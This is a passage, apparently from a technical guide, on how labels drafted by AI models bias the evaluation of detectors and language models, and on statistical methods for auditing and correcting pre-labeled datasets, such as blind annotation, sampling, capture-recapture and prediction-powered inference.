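| People who saw that model's suggestions | 0.79 | 0.79 |

On one label, GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. The label for people who based their vaccination decision on data applied to 4 excerpts in the unaided version and 19 in the version with GPT-4's suggestions. Anyone studying why people got vaccinated would draw different conclusions from the two versions.

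Llama also scored 0.62 when GPT-4's own labels served as the reference, compared with 0.44 against labels from unaided annotators. As with the parsers, two separately developed models agreed more with each other than with human annotators.

The experiment doesn't establish which set of labels was better. It had no expert labels, the categories leave room for interpretation, and the suggestions may have reminded people of labels they would have overlooked. Even if the suggestions improved the labels, a score of 0.79 mostly measures how closely people followed the model being tested. The shift should usually be smaller for less subjective questions, such as whether a street contains a pedestrian.

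Tests of the reviewers can go wrong in the same way. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) describes a test in which 51 high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from an AI classifier. The classifier had learned from labels in the same public repository as the test images. The students' scores against the repository's labels rose significantly with the AI's help, from 60.4% to 65.3%.

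One radiologist and two trainees then relabeled the images without seeing the old labels, and judged 23 of the 50 too ambiguous to call. On the other 27, the students improved from 78.4% to 80.8%, which wasn't significant. This doesn't prove that the AI was unhelpful, because there were so few images and the three readers often disagreed. Still, a labeling team can't trust an undercorrection rate measured against labels that share the model's mistakes, because accepting one of those mistakes counts as correct and fixing it counts as wrong.

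### References that depend on who proposed the candidates

In the experiments on grammar and conversations, people could replace the model's answer with their own, but annotators can often only judge candidates that a model has selected. *ECCV Caption* (Chun, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used this process to correct a test of models that match captions to photographs. The original dataset, COCO Caption, pairs each caption with a single photograph, although a caption about a man with a tennis racket fits many of them. People could not have checked every combination by hand, so five models each proposed their top five matches and crowdworkers judged those.

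Chun and colleagues also built five smaller references, each limited to one model's candidates, to measure how the choice of model affected the test. The table shows how often each model's first choice of photograph counted as a match, with partial matches counting half. Each row is a reference, and each column is a tested model.

| Reference built from | PVSE | VSRN | PCME | ViLT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
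| PVSE's candidates | 76.5 | 68.0 | 67.7 | 59.5 | 51.7 |
| VSRN's candidates | 63.6 | 80.1 | 64.3 | 59.8 | 51.5 |
| PCME's candidates | 67.6 | 69.0 | 77.3 | 58.8 | 52.6 |
| ViLT's candidates | 45.3 | 51.1 | 46.0 | 62.0 | 42.8 |
| CLIP's candidates | 42.0 | 47.2 | 44.1 | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| All five models' candidates | 76.6 | 80.1 | 77.4 | 72.4 | 64.3 |

Every model ranks first on the reference built from its own candidates, although CLIP ties with ViLT. Other models lose points, as model B did, when they find good matches that the proposing model missed, because nobody has judged those pairs and they count as errors.

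The table also gives another reason to doubt that an outside model is neutral. PVSE beats ViLT by 3.8 points on VSRN's candidates, but ViLT beats PVSE by 7.3 points on CLIP's. The winner depended on which model proposed the candidates, even though neither PVSE nor ViLT had proposed them.

Chun and colleagues found that the bias shrinks as more models contribute candidates, and they recommend using several. They measured the bias as the distance from the scores obtained with all five models, which they treated as the best available approximation of the truth. The five-model reference therefore has zero bias by definition, and its real bias is unknown. It still lacks any matches that all five models overlooked.

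Teams that test language models sometimes let another model supply the whole answer key. On questions with a single right answer, the resulting error has a simple form. A model scores a point when it and the key are both right, or when both make the same mistake. Its true accuracy consists of the questions on which both are right plus those it gets right where the key is wrong. Subtracting one from the other gives

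measured accuracy − true accuracy = (same mistake as the key) − (right where the key is wrong).

Suppose a test has 100 questions and the answer key is wrong on 10 of them. If a weak model gives the key's wrong answer on 6 of those 10 and the correct answer on 1, its score is five points above its true accuracy. If a strong model gives the key's wrong answer on 2 and the correct answer on 6, its score is four points below its true accuracy. A perfect model scores 90%, because its correct answers to all 10 are marked wrong.

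*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports this pattern in practice. Each model used as the answer key inflated the measured accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company or family, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of this correlation arises because capable models tend to resemble one another, but a link remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. As detectors improve, the labels may lower the measured scores of more of them, as with model B.

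### When rankings survive

Many tests are only meant to show which of two models is better, and flawed reference labels can still be used for that if the flaws affect both models about equally. Penquitt and colleagues scored six detectors on the original labels of their four datasets and again after re-annotation. They conclude that the rankings remained largely stable, although the scores changed. The table gives average precision on two of the datasets.

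| Detector | COCO, original | COCO, new | KITTI, original | KITTI, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 56.9 | 52.1 | 29.2 | 39.4 |
| RT-DETR | 52.4 | 47.2 | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8 | 51.7 | 47.8 | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.1 | 43.1 | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| YOLO-World | 44.5 | 43.8 | 19.9 | 24.4 |
| OWL-ViT | 28.7 | 28.6 | 9.3 | 9.6 |

On COCO, most scores fell by four to five points, but only two pairs of detectors ranked next to each other swapped places. On Pascal VOC, one pair did. A team choosing a detector for everyday photographs would have made much the same choice with either set of labels.

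The ranking was less stable on street scenes. Grounding DINO rose from fourth place to first on KITTI and from fourth to second on Cityscapes. It is a general-purpose detector, while RT-DETR, YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN had been trained on the original labels. Penquitt and colleagues think the general-purpose detectors gained on KITTI because many of their supposed false alarms were real objects that now had labels, as with model B. They suspect the other three had become biased toward the original data. KITTI exaggerates the effect because the new labels also cover regions the original dataset marked to be ignored.

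This evidence supports a limited version of the reply. People had drawn most of the original boxes, so none of the six detectors had the advantage of having drafted them. The parser and caption experiments used references drafted by one of the competitors, and the order changed readily. The size of the lead also matters. In the parser experiment, the choice of reference shifted the gap between parsers by about four points in either direction, so a parser with a true lead of ten points would have stayed ahead on all three references.

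Model-drafted labels are therefore usually good enough for choosing between two settings of the same detector, since both versions are probably about equally related to the labeling model. They are riskier for comparing a retrained version of the labeling model with a detector of a different design, or for choosing between models whose scores differ by less than the likely bias.

A safety claim needs an absolute rate, which a stable ranking doesn't provide. Suppose a requirement allows a detector to miss at most 1.2% of pedestrians. Model A passes because its miss rate on the test is 1.0%, but its true rate is 1.4%. If the test understated every model's miss rate by the same amount, the ranking would be correct and every rate would still be wrong. Estimates of how often two channels fail together also start from absolute rates, so they contain this error too.

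### Warning signs in test results

A score above the level of human agreement is one reason to examine the test labels more closely. Berzak and colleagues had pairs of students annotate 300 newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank, the standard test for English parsers at the time, without seeing any parser output. After an independent review of each version, the pairs agreed on the part of speech of 95.65% of the words. Automatic taggers had been scoring above 97% on the Penn Treebank for more than a decade. The treebank's creators had favored correcting a tagger's output over annotating from scratch because they found it faster and more consistent.

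Such a score doesn't prove there is a problem. If two annotators are each right on 97.8% of the words and never make the same mistake, they agree on 0.978² = 95.65% of them. A tagger that is right on 97.2% scores above their agreement but is less accurate than either person. It is fairer to score a blind annotator and the model against the same reference. If the model scores higher, it may be more accurate, or it may have learned the reference's conventions and mistakes. On the five relabeled Waymo recordings, DetZero's boxes matched the published labels better than people's boxes did. Either explanation could account for those scores, so someone has to look at the cases where the person and the reference disagree.

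Unusually small variation in scores between scenes is another sign. Night, rain and crowds normally make some scenes much harder than others. If a detector scores almost equally well on all of them, the labels may be missing whatever it finds hard. The small spread also makes the result look more precise. With 76 scans and the standard deviations that Juni and colleagues report, the margin of error is about 0.013 against expert labels and 0.003 against model-made ones. The second margin would put the true score between 0.970 and 0.976, but the score against expert labels is 0.897. Small variation can have an innocent explanation here too, since scores close to the maximum have little room to vary.

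The most direct sign is a gap between a model's scores on model-drafted labels and its scores on blind labels. Both sets of labels must cover the same images, or a difference in difficulty could produce the gap. Juni and colleagues recommend treating a reference as too close to the model if scores against it are both much higher and much less spread out than scores against expert labels. Blind annotators can also cause a gap by overlooking objects or following a different labeling policy, so a team should inspect the disagreements before attributing the gap to the labeling model.

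Blind labels also help determine whether a difference between two models is real. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied panels of language-model judges that vote on which answers are correct. The errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21. In up to 28% of the comparisons, one system appeared significantly better only because the analysis ignored these shared errors. The researchers recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share.

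For a detector, the blind set can be smaller than the full test set because it only has to measure what the existing labels hide. The true miss rate has two parts:

true miss rate = (labeled people the model misses + unlabeled people it misses) / all people.

For model A these are 1.0% and 0.4%. The existing test has plenty of data to measure the first part. To estimate the second to within ±0.2 points, annotators would need to label random images containing about 3,800 pedestrians in total. Measuring the whole 1.4% rate that precisely from blind labels alone would take about 13,300. Both figures assume that each pedestrian is missed independently, but people hidden behind the same van tend to be missed together, so a real sample would have to be larger.

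## Auditing and correcting a pre-labeled dataset

The team that owns the dataset in the running example sees 9,960 pedestrian labels and no sign that 40 are missing. An audit compares a sample of these labels with labels from people who never saw the model's output, and uses the differences to estimate how many errors the whole dataset contains. It has seven steps:

1. Record which labels began as model output.
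2. Draw a random sample of images, with extra images from conditions in which the labeling model is weak.
3. Have people annotate the sample blind.
4. Match the two sets of labels.
5. Have someone settle each difference without knowing which label came from the model.
6. Estimate the rate of each type of error, with a margin of error.
7. Decide what to relabel.

### Recording origins and drawing the sample

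The record of label origins that a safety assessor might request also helps auditors if it shows whether a reviewer accepted, changed or added each label. They can then calculate separate error rates for accepted proposals and for labels that people added. If they discover that one version of the model misses people in dark coats, they can also find every batch that version labeled.

To find omissions, auditors have to sample images rather than labels, because a missed object has no label to sample. For the same reason, they can't rely on labels to decide which images need extra attention, but they can use information that doesn't depend on the labels, such as the time of day, the weather or a map of streets with roadside parking.

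Suppose streets with parked cars contain 2,000 of the 10,000 pedestrians and 32 of the 40 omissions, a rate of 1.6%. The other streets contain 8,000 pedestrians and eight omissions, a rate of 0.1%. A simple random sample of 3,000 pedestrians would include about 600 from streets with parked cars, with a margin of error of 1.0 percentage point for that group. If the auditors take 1,500 from each group instead, that margin shrinks to 0.6 points. To get the overall rate, they then have to weight each group's rate by its share of pedestrians, which gives 0.2 × 1.6% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 0.4%. Without the weights, they would get about 0.85%, more than twice the true rate.

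### How many objects to check

If auditors check 3,000 independently sampled pedestrians and find that all have labels, the true omission rate may still be above zero. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding no omissions in a sample this size would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. When a sample contains no omissions, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of objects checked.

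If the sample does contain omissions, the Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n the number of objects, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The simpler formula p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n) can produce a lower limit below zero when errors are rare.

| Objects checked | Omissions found | Observed rate | Range for the true rate |
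|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0% | up to 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0% | up to 0.1% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.03% to 0.29% |
| 3,000 | 12 | 0.4% | 0.23% to 0.70% |
| 12,000 | 48 | 0.4% | 0.30% to 0.53% |

Small groups need their own error estimates. A simple random sample of 3,000 pedestrians would include about 30 with only a head and shoulder visible. If 11 of those had no label, the estimated share of such pedestrians without labels would range from 22% to 54%. That range is too wide to track progress, but even its low end would indicate a serious problem.

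The table assumes that every object adds independent information, and objects from the same drive don't. The same pedestrian may appear in 100 frames, and a model that misses her in one will probably miss her in the next. Different people on one drive also share the weather, the light and the row of parked vans. Survey statisticians account for this with an effective sample size,

effective n = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

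where k is the number of objects per drive and ρ is the correlation between the errors on two objects from the same drive. If 3,000 pedestrians come from 100 drives and ρ is 0.1, the effective sample is 3,000 / 3.9, or about 770. Finding no omissions would then only show that the rate is below 0.4%, and 12 omissions would give a range of 0.14% to 1.2%. If the same number came from 1,000 drives, three from each, the effective sample would be 2,500. It is therefore better to take a few images from many drives than many images from a few.

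### Annotating the sample blind

The blind annotators should follow the same labeling policy as the original reviewers but be different people, since the reviewers may remember the model's proposals. If the dataset was labeled offline, the annotators also need the later frames, because some labels can't be confirmed without them.

The 2026 relabeling project by Penquitt and colleagues gives some evidence that people search less thoroughly when boxes are already there. For the Cityscapes training images, annotators saw the original boxes and only had to add missing ones. For the validation images, they started from scratch. They found missing boxes equal to 7.6% of the original labels in the training images and 12.2% in the validation images. The two sets contain different streets, which may explain part of the gap.

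The same project timed each task on Cityscapes. An annotator took an average of 2.7 seconds to search an image for one class, 11.6 seconds to draw or check a box, and 1.7 seconds to judge a box's class. At these rates, three searches of 300 images with ten pedestrians each would take about 40 minutes. Drawing and checking the 3,000 boxes would take 19 hours, and collecting 11 opinions on each class another 15. The search estimate is too low for crowded streets, because the average includes many images with no object of the class. An audit that only looks for omissions can still avoid most of this work if people mark pedestrians with points and draw boxes only where a point has no matching label.

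Blind annotators miss objects too, so the measured rate is usually a lower limit. If they overlook a quarter of the 12 omissions in the sample, they find nine, and the measured rate is 0.3% instead of 0.4%.

### Matching and settling differences

Penquitt and colleagues matched new boxes to original boxes in order of overlap and required an IoU of at least 0.5. They counted an unmatched new box as a missing label if its IoU with every original box was 0.1 or less, and as a misplaced label if its IoU with any original box was higher than that. They counted a wrong class only where two boxes overlapped by more than 0.7. These rules can misclassify omissions in a crowd. If an unlabeled person's box overlaps a neighbor's, the software may report the neighbor's box as misplaced. Auditors counting omissions should therefore also check the boxes reported as misplaced.

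A mismatch between an original label and a new one doesn't show which one is wrong. After the relabeling, experts reviewed all 5,435 original boxes that matched none of the new ones and decided that 3,894 of them (72%) belonged in the dataset. The share ranged from 53% on Cityscapes to 95% on Pascal VOC. An auditor who treated the new labels as the truth would have counted those 3,894 boxes as errors.

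Those experts reviewed only original boxes, so a general preference for one source could have influenced the result. In an audit, the person who settles differences should see boxes from both sources in random order and in the same style, with no hint of their origin. Otherwise, the model's proposals could again bias the decision. Including some objects on which both sources agree also helps keep the person from assuming that every case is doubtful.

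Reviewers should be able to mark a case as not covered by the labeling policy. On KITTI, Penquitt and colleagues counted 22,710 missing boxes. Of these, 6,650 lay outside the "don't care" regions, where the dataset's creators had deliberately left objects unlabeled. Of those 6,650, 397 were also at least 40 pixels high and clear enough for 80% of annotators to agree on the class. All three counts are correct, but each uses a different rule for which missing boxes to include. A team should decide which objects need a label before it sees the audit results.

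### How much people leave out

The relabeling project also provides the best available evidence on how complete hand-made labels are. It had three stages, and an object that nobody marked with a point in the first stage couldn't be included in the later ones. To measure completeness, experts then reviewed 600 images from each dataset, or 500 for Cityscapes, and counted every visible object missing from the old and new labels.

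| Dataset | Original labels | New labels | Change | Omitted before | Omitted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | +5.1% | 11.1% | 3.8% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | +8.6% | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | +40.0% | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | +60.0% | 41.5% | 11.6% |

KITTI's 41.5% includes objects in the "don't care" regions, so most of it reflects a policy rather than carelessness. The 6,650 missing boxes outside those regions would give a comparable rate of roughly 14%. COCO's large increase arose partly because its creators often drew one box around a crowd of people or a bowl of fruit, while the new annotators labeled each item. The number of carrot labels, for example, rose from 371 to 2,039.

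Even with these allowances, more than a tenth of the visible objects in each of the four datasets had no original label. Finding omissions in a pre-labeled dataset therefore doesn't prove that the labeling model caused them. To determine the cause, auditors need a record of each label's origin or a comparable batch that people labeled from scratch.

### Estimating what both sets of labels lack

An object that appears in neither set produces no difference to settle, but auditors can estimate how many there are from the overlap between the two sets. Suppose the existing labels contain 950 pedestrians, the blind annotators found 900, and 880 appear in both. The blind annotators found 880 of the 950, or 92.6%. If they found the same share of all pedestrians, the total is

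950 × 900 / 880 ≈ 972.

The two sets together contain 950 + 900 − 880 = 970 pedestrians, so about two would be missing from both. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

The calculation assumes that being in one set doesn't make a pedestrian more likely to be in the other. This is rarely true in street images, because a person who is mostly hidden is hard for both models and people to find. If the images really contain 1,000 pedestrians, 30 are missing from both sets, but the calculation gives a total of 972. The existing labels then appear to omit 2.3% of pedestrians when they actually omit 5%.

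The four relabeled datasets show how large this effect can be. Penquitt and colleagues combined the new labels with the original boxes that experts had accepted, then measured the omission rate again. If the two sets of misses were independent, the combined rate would equal the product of the two separate rates.

| Dataset | Expected if misses were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 0.4% | 2.8% |
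| COCO | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| Pascal VOC | 1.7% | 7.2% |
| KITTI | 4.8% | 10.6% |

The measured rates are two to seven times as high as expected. Part of the gap arose because the researchers left out accepted boxes when new annotators couldn't agree on the class. On COCO this affected only about 1% of objects, so shared misses must explain most of the gap. People made both sets of labels for these datasets, whereas a model and a person may overlook somewhat different objects. Even so, a two-list estimate is best treated as a minimum.

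Matching errors have the opposite effect. If the software fails to match 20 of the 880 shared pedestrians because their boxes fit badly, the estimate rises from 972 to 994. False boxes in either set also raise it.

### Other sources of a second opinion

Blind annotation is slow, so teams may want to use another method for part of the audit. A second opinion is useful to the extent that its mistakes differ from the labeling model's.

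| Source | What it shares with the labeling model | What it may add |
|---|---|---|
| Blind annotators | The recording, the labeling policy, and trouble with small or hidden objects | Objects that are easy for people but unusual for the model |
| A differently trained model | The recording, and often some training data or a pretrained base | Objects that the first model's training labels left out |
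| Another sensor | The viewpoint, and the labels if its detector learned from them | People in darkness or glare |
| A later, closer view | Usually the same sensor and detector | People who step into the open |

When a detector is used to find label errors, its training can matter more than its average precision. Penquitt and colleagues looked for label errors in KITTI by ranking two detectors' unmatched detections by confidence. Cascade R-CNN, which had been trained on KITTI, had an average precision of 54 on the original labels, while Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, reached only 25. Yet Grounding DINO was much better at finding label errors, with an F1 score of 59% against 29%. Cascade R-CNN had presumably learned to treat the kinds of objects that KITTI leaves unlabeled as background. The gap was smaller for large, clear errors (29% against 20%), so KITTI's "don't care" regions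 probably account for much of the overall gap.

A lidar on the car's roof can detect the woman behind the van in the dark, but if the van blocks the camera's view of her, it probably blocks the lidar's too. A view from a few seconds later avoids this problem. Auditors can look for tracks that begin in the middle of the road close to the car, and check where that person was in earlier frames.

Several sensors can also provide an estimate without any human labels. Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019), in *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, asked whether engineers need a reference truth to assess cameras, lidar and radar. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* describes their method as Bayesian inference, which starts from a plausible range for each sensor's reliability and narrows it as data come in. The aim is to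 learn these reliabilities from data from a fleet of cars. The software must first identify which detections belong to the same object. Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Associating sensor data and reference truth labels*, did this by tracking objects, grouping the tracks from different sensors, and converting the result to yes-or-no data.

As in the two-list estimate, one sensor's detections can be used to estimate another's recall. If the camera detects 98% of the pedestrians that the lidar detects, its recall is about 98%, provided that the two sensors' misses are unrelated. Radar can provide a second estimate. If the camera detects only 90% of the pedestrians that radar detects, the camera and the lidar may be missing the same people. Comparing the sensors cannot reveal a pedestrian that all three miss, such as one hidden behind a van.

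Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, studied a system that fails when more than half of its sensors make an unacceptable error. They found that testing such a system on the road is feasible if the sensors' errors are only weakly dependent. Detectors trained on the same labels may not meet this condition.

*Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) applies a related method to a lane-keeping system in production cars. It traces the method to medical statistics, where researchers estimate the accuracy of several imperfect tests without a perfect one to compare them against. Some versions relax the assumption that the tests' errors are independent, but they need other assumptions about which errors the tests share. A labeling team can therefore use sensor comparisons to find individual omissions with little effort,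 but the comparisons are weak evidence that few omissions remain.

### Software that searches for label errors

Most tools for finding label errors compare a detector's output with the labels and rank the disagreements. Loss inspection ranks them by training loss, ObjectLab also considers the estimated label quality of the whole image, and MetaDetect uses a second model to predict whether each detection is correct. Penquitt and colleagues tested all three on the real errors they had found, along with a simple baseline that ranks unmatched detections by the detector's own confidence. The table gives each method's best F1 score.

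| Method | Cityscapes | COCO | KITTI | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector confidence | 34% | 44% | 59% | 44% |
| ObjectLab | 30% | 31% | 37% | 26% |
| MetaDetect | 28% | 31% | 24% | 36% |
| Loss inspection | 26% | 19% | 23% | 10% |

The simple baseline performed best on every dataset, though loss inspection had to use Cascade R-CNN while the other methods used Grounding DINO. For large, clear errors, however, MetaDetect did slightly better than the baseline on COCO and Pascal VOC and much better on KITTI, so the best method depends on which errors matter.

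Earlier papers had reported good results for such tools, mainly on artificial errors. This contrast is between separate studies, so it doesn't isolate the effect of using artificial errors. A plausible reason for it is that researchers usually create artificial omissions by deleting labels at random, whereas real omissions are concentrated among small and hidden objects. In *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) trained a network to find labels that they had deleted, changed or invented. For Cityscapes, they altered only objects with an area of at least 800 pixels, which leaves out the small ones. Their method beat existing tools on nearly every measure with artificial errors. They report that it also did better on real errors, and they released 459 real errors they had found in Cityscapes.

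These tools are more useful for correcting a dataset than for measuring how many errors it contains. On Cityscapes, the confidence baseline found 44% of the errors, and 28% of its suggestions were right. A reviewer would check three or four suggestions for each real error, which is far less work than searching every image. But a team that fixed everything the tool found would still leave more than half of the errors. In the earlier project on KITTI pedestrians, Penquitt and colleagues found that even the best tools missed up to 66% of the errors.

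### Correcting an estimate from many auto-labels

Teams also use labels to describe their data, for example to report how many pedestrians an average image contains. Auto-labels can answer this for millions of images, but the answer inherits the model's errors. Blind labels avoid those errors but cover few images. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. For an average, their formula is

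estimate = average of f over the N auto-labeled images − average of (f − Y) over the n blind-labeled images,

where f is the value from the auto-labels and Y the value from the blind labels. The second term measures how far off the auto-labels are where people have checked them. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y) / n + variance of f / N).

Suppose a model finds an average of 9.90 pedestrians per image in 100,000 images. In a separate random sample of 400 images, it finds 9.70 and blind annotators find 9.82, so f − Y averages −0.12. The corrected estimate is 9.90 + 0.12 = 10.02. If the number of pedestrians has a standard deviation of 6 and the difference f − Y one of 0.4, the margin of error is

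1.96 × √(0.16 / 400 + 36 / 100,000) = 0.05.

From the 400 blind-labeled images alone, the team would get 9.82 with a margin of 0.59. Reaching a margin of 0.05 without the auto-labels would require about 47,000 blind-labeled images.

The method works so well here because the auto-labels predict the number of pedestrians closely. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the fraction of blind labels saved is roughly R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain. The two-part estimate of model A's true miss rate follows the same principle.

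The existing labels don't help estimate the omission rate. If they are treated as correct, no image has any omissions, so the whole estimate comes from the blind sample. A second detector can help if it produces more unmatched detections in images that really have omissions. The team would then use the number of unmatched detections in each image as the prediction.

Prediction-powered inference fails or loses its value in several situations:

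- **The blind sample comes from different conditions.** If people label only daytime images and the model misses more pedestrians at night, the correction is too small. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some differences of this kind, but the basic formula requires both samples to come from the same population.
- **The model has trained on the blind labels.** It may then reproduce them almost perfectly, so that f − Y is close to zero and the estimate stays near 9.90. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) offers a solution for teams that have to use the same blind labels to train the model and correct the estimate.
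- **The model predicts poorly.** The margin can then be wider than with blind labels alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) adds a weight λ that determines how much the predictions count. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that with a suitable λ, the result is at least as precise as with human labels alone.
- **The sample is small or clustered.** *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* found its formulas noticeably less accurate with fewer than 20 labeled examples. It leaves clustered data, such as many images from one drive, to future work.
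- **The blind labels are wrong.** The formula treats Y as the truth. If the annotators overlook the woman behind the van as well, the corrected estimate omits her too.

### Deciding what to relabel

The audit's error rates for each group show where relabeling will correct the most errors per image. In the parked-car example, streets with parked cars have 32 omissions in about 200 images, and the other streets have eight in about 800. Searching only those 200 images could find up to 80% of the omissions with about a fifth of the work of searching them all.

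Some missing labels matter more than others. *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (2023) points out that it is typically unclear which missed or false objects would cause the vehicle itself to fail. A missing label for a pedestrian about to step into the car's path deserves attention before one for a pedestrian on a distant sidewalk. If the team can't decide from the image, they can mark the region as one to ignore, so that no uncertain label is used to train or test a detector.

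A team should correct the test set first, because it needs reliable test labels to tell whether correcting the training set helped. When Penquitt and colleagues trained the YOLOv8 detector on the new Pascal VOC labels instead of the original ones, its average precision rose by 0.9 points on the new test labels but fell by 2.2 on the original ones. A team that still used the original test labels would have concluded that the correction made the detector worse. On each set of test labels, though, the model trained on matching labels scored higher, so the gain on the new labels isn't independent proof that they are better.

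Low-quality review may introduce more errors than it fixes, as Penquitt and colleagues warn in their earlier KITTI project. For the reference labels, they asked at least 22 questions about each box and added more where people disagreed. Most teams can't afford that many questions for every label, but they can ask for more opinions where the first few reviewers disagree. After the correction, the team can check a new random sample to see whether the error rate has fallen. Rechecking the old sample would only show that the team had fixed the errors it already knew about.

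### What practitioners report

For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe about how annotation works in practice. A second paper from the same project, *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), covers the instructions that annotators receive. The interviews suggest that some teams lack several of the steps above.

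One problem is missing records. A head of research said their team couldn't trace which version of the annotations had caused which issue. Saeeda and colleagues report that companies commonly keep their guidelines under version control. This is little help to an auditor unless the company also records which version applied to each batch of labels.

Review budgets can also shrink, and a quality expert described how manual checks fell from 10% to 5%. The percentage is a poor guide to whether this is enough, because the margin of error depends on how many objects people check, not on their share of the dataset. With 10,000 pedestrians, a 5% sample contains 500, which is too few to rule out an omission rate of 0.6%. With a million pedestrians, it contains 50,000, which is more than most audits need. Either way, the sample has to be random and the checkers have to search whole images.

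Independent checks also appear to be rare. Saeeda and colleagues list the high cost of independent verification as one cause of undetected errors. One researcher said tools had "rubber-stamped" labels and annotators trusted the output too much. Another recalled that annotation companies aimed for 95% accuracy but relied on manual review to reach it. A single target like this can hide a much higher error rate in labels of people with only a head and shoulder visible.

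Even a careful audit needs a policy for settling disputed cases, and several interviewees didn't have one. Guidelines didn't specify which pedestrians were "relevant", and a supervisor might change a label because they interpreted it differently. The problems experts mentioned most often were missing feedback and unbalanced data. Without feedback, annotators kept repeating the same mistakes.

The researchers chose participants for their expertise, not at random, so the interviews can't show how common these gaps are. One author works for Kognic, an annotation company with an interest in the subject. Still, participants from carmakers, suppliers and annotation providers described similar problems. Several also said that skipping quality work had cost more than it saved. One estimated that fixing errors caused by tight budgets cost three times as much as labeling properly from the start.
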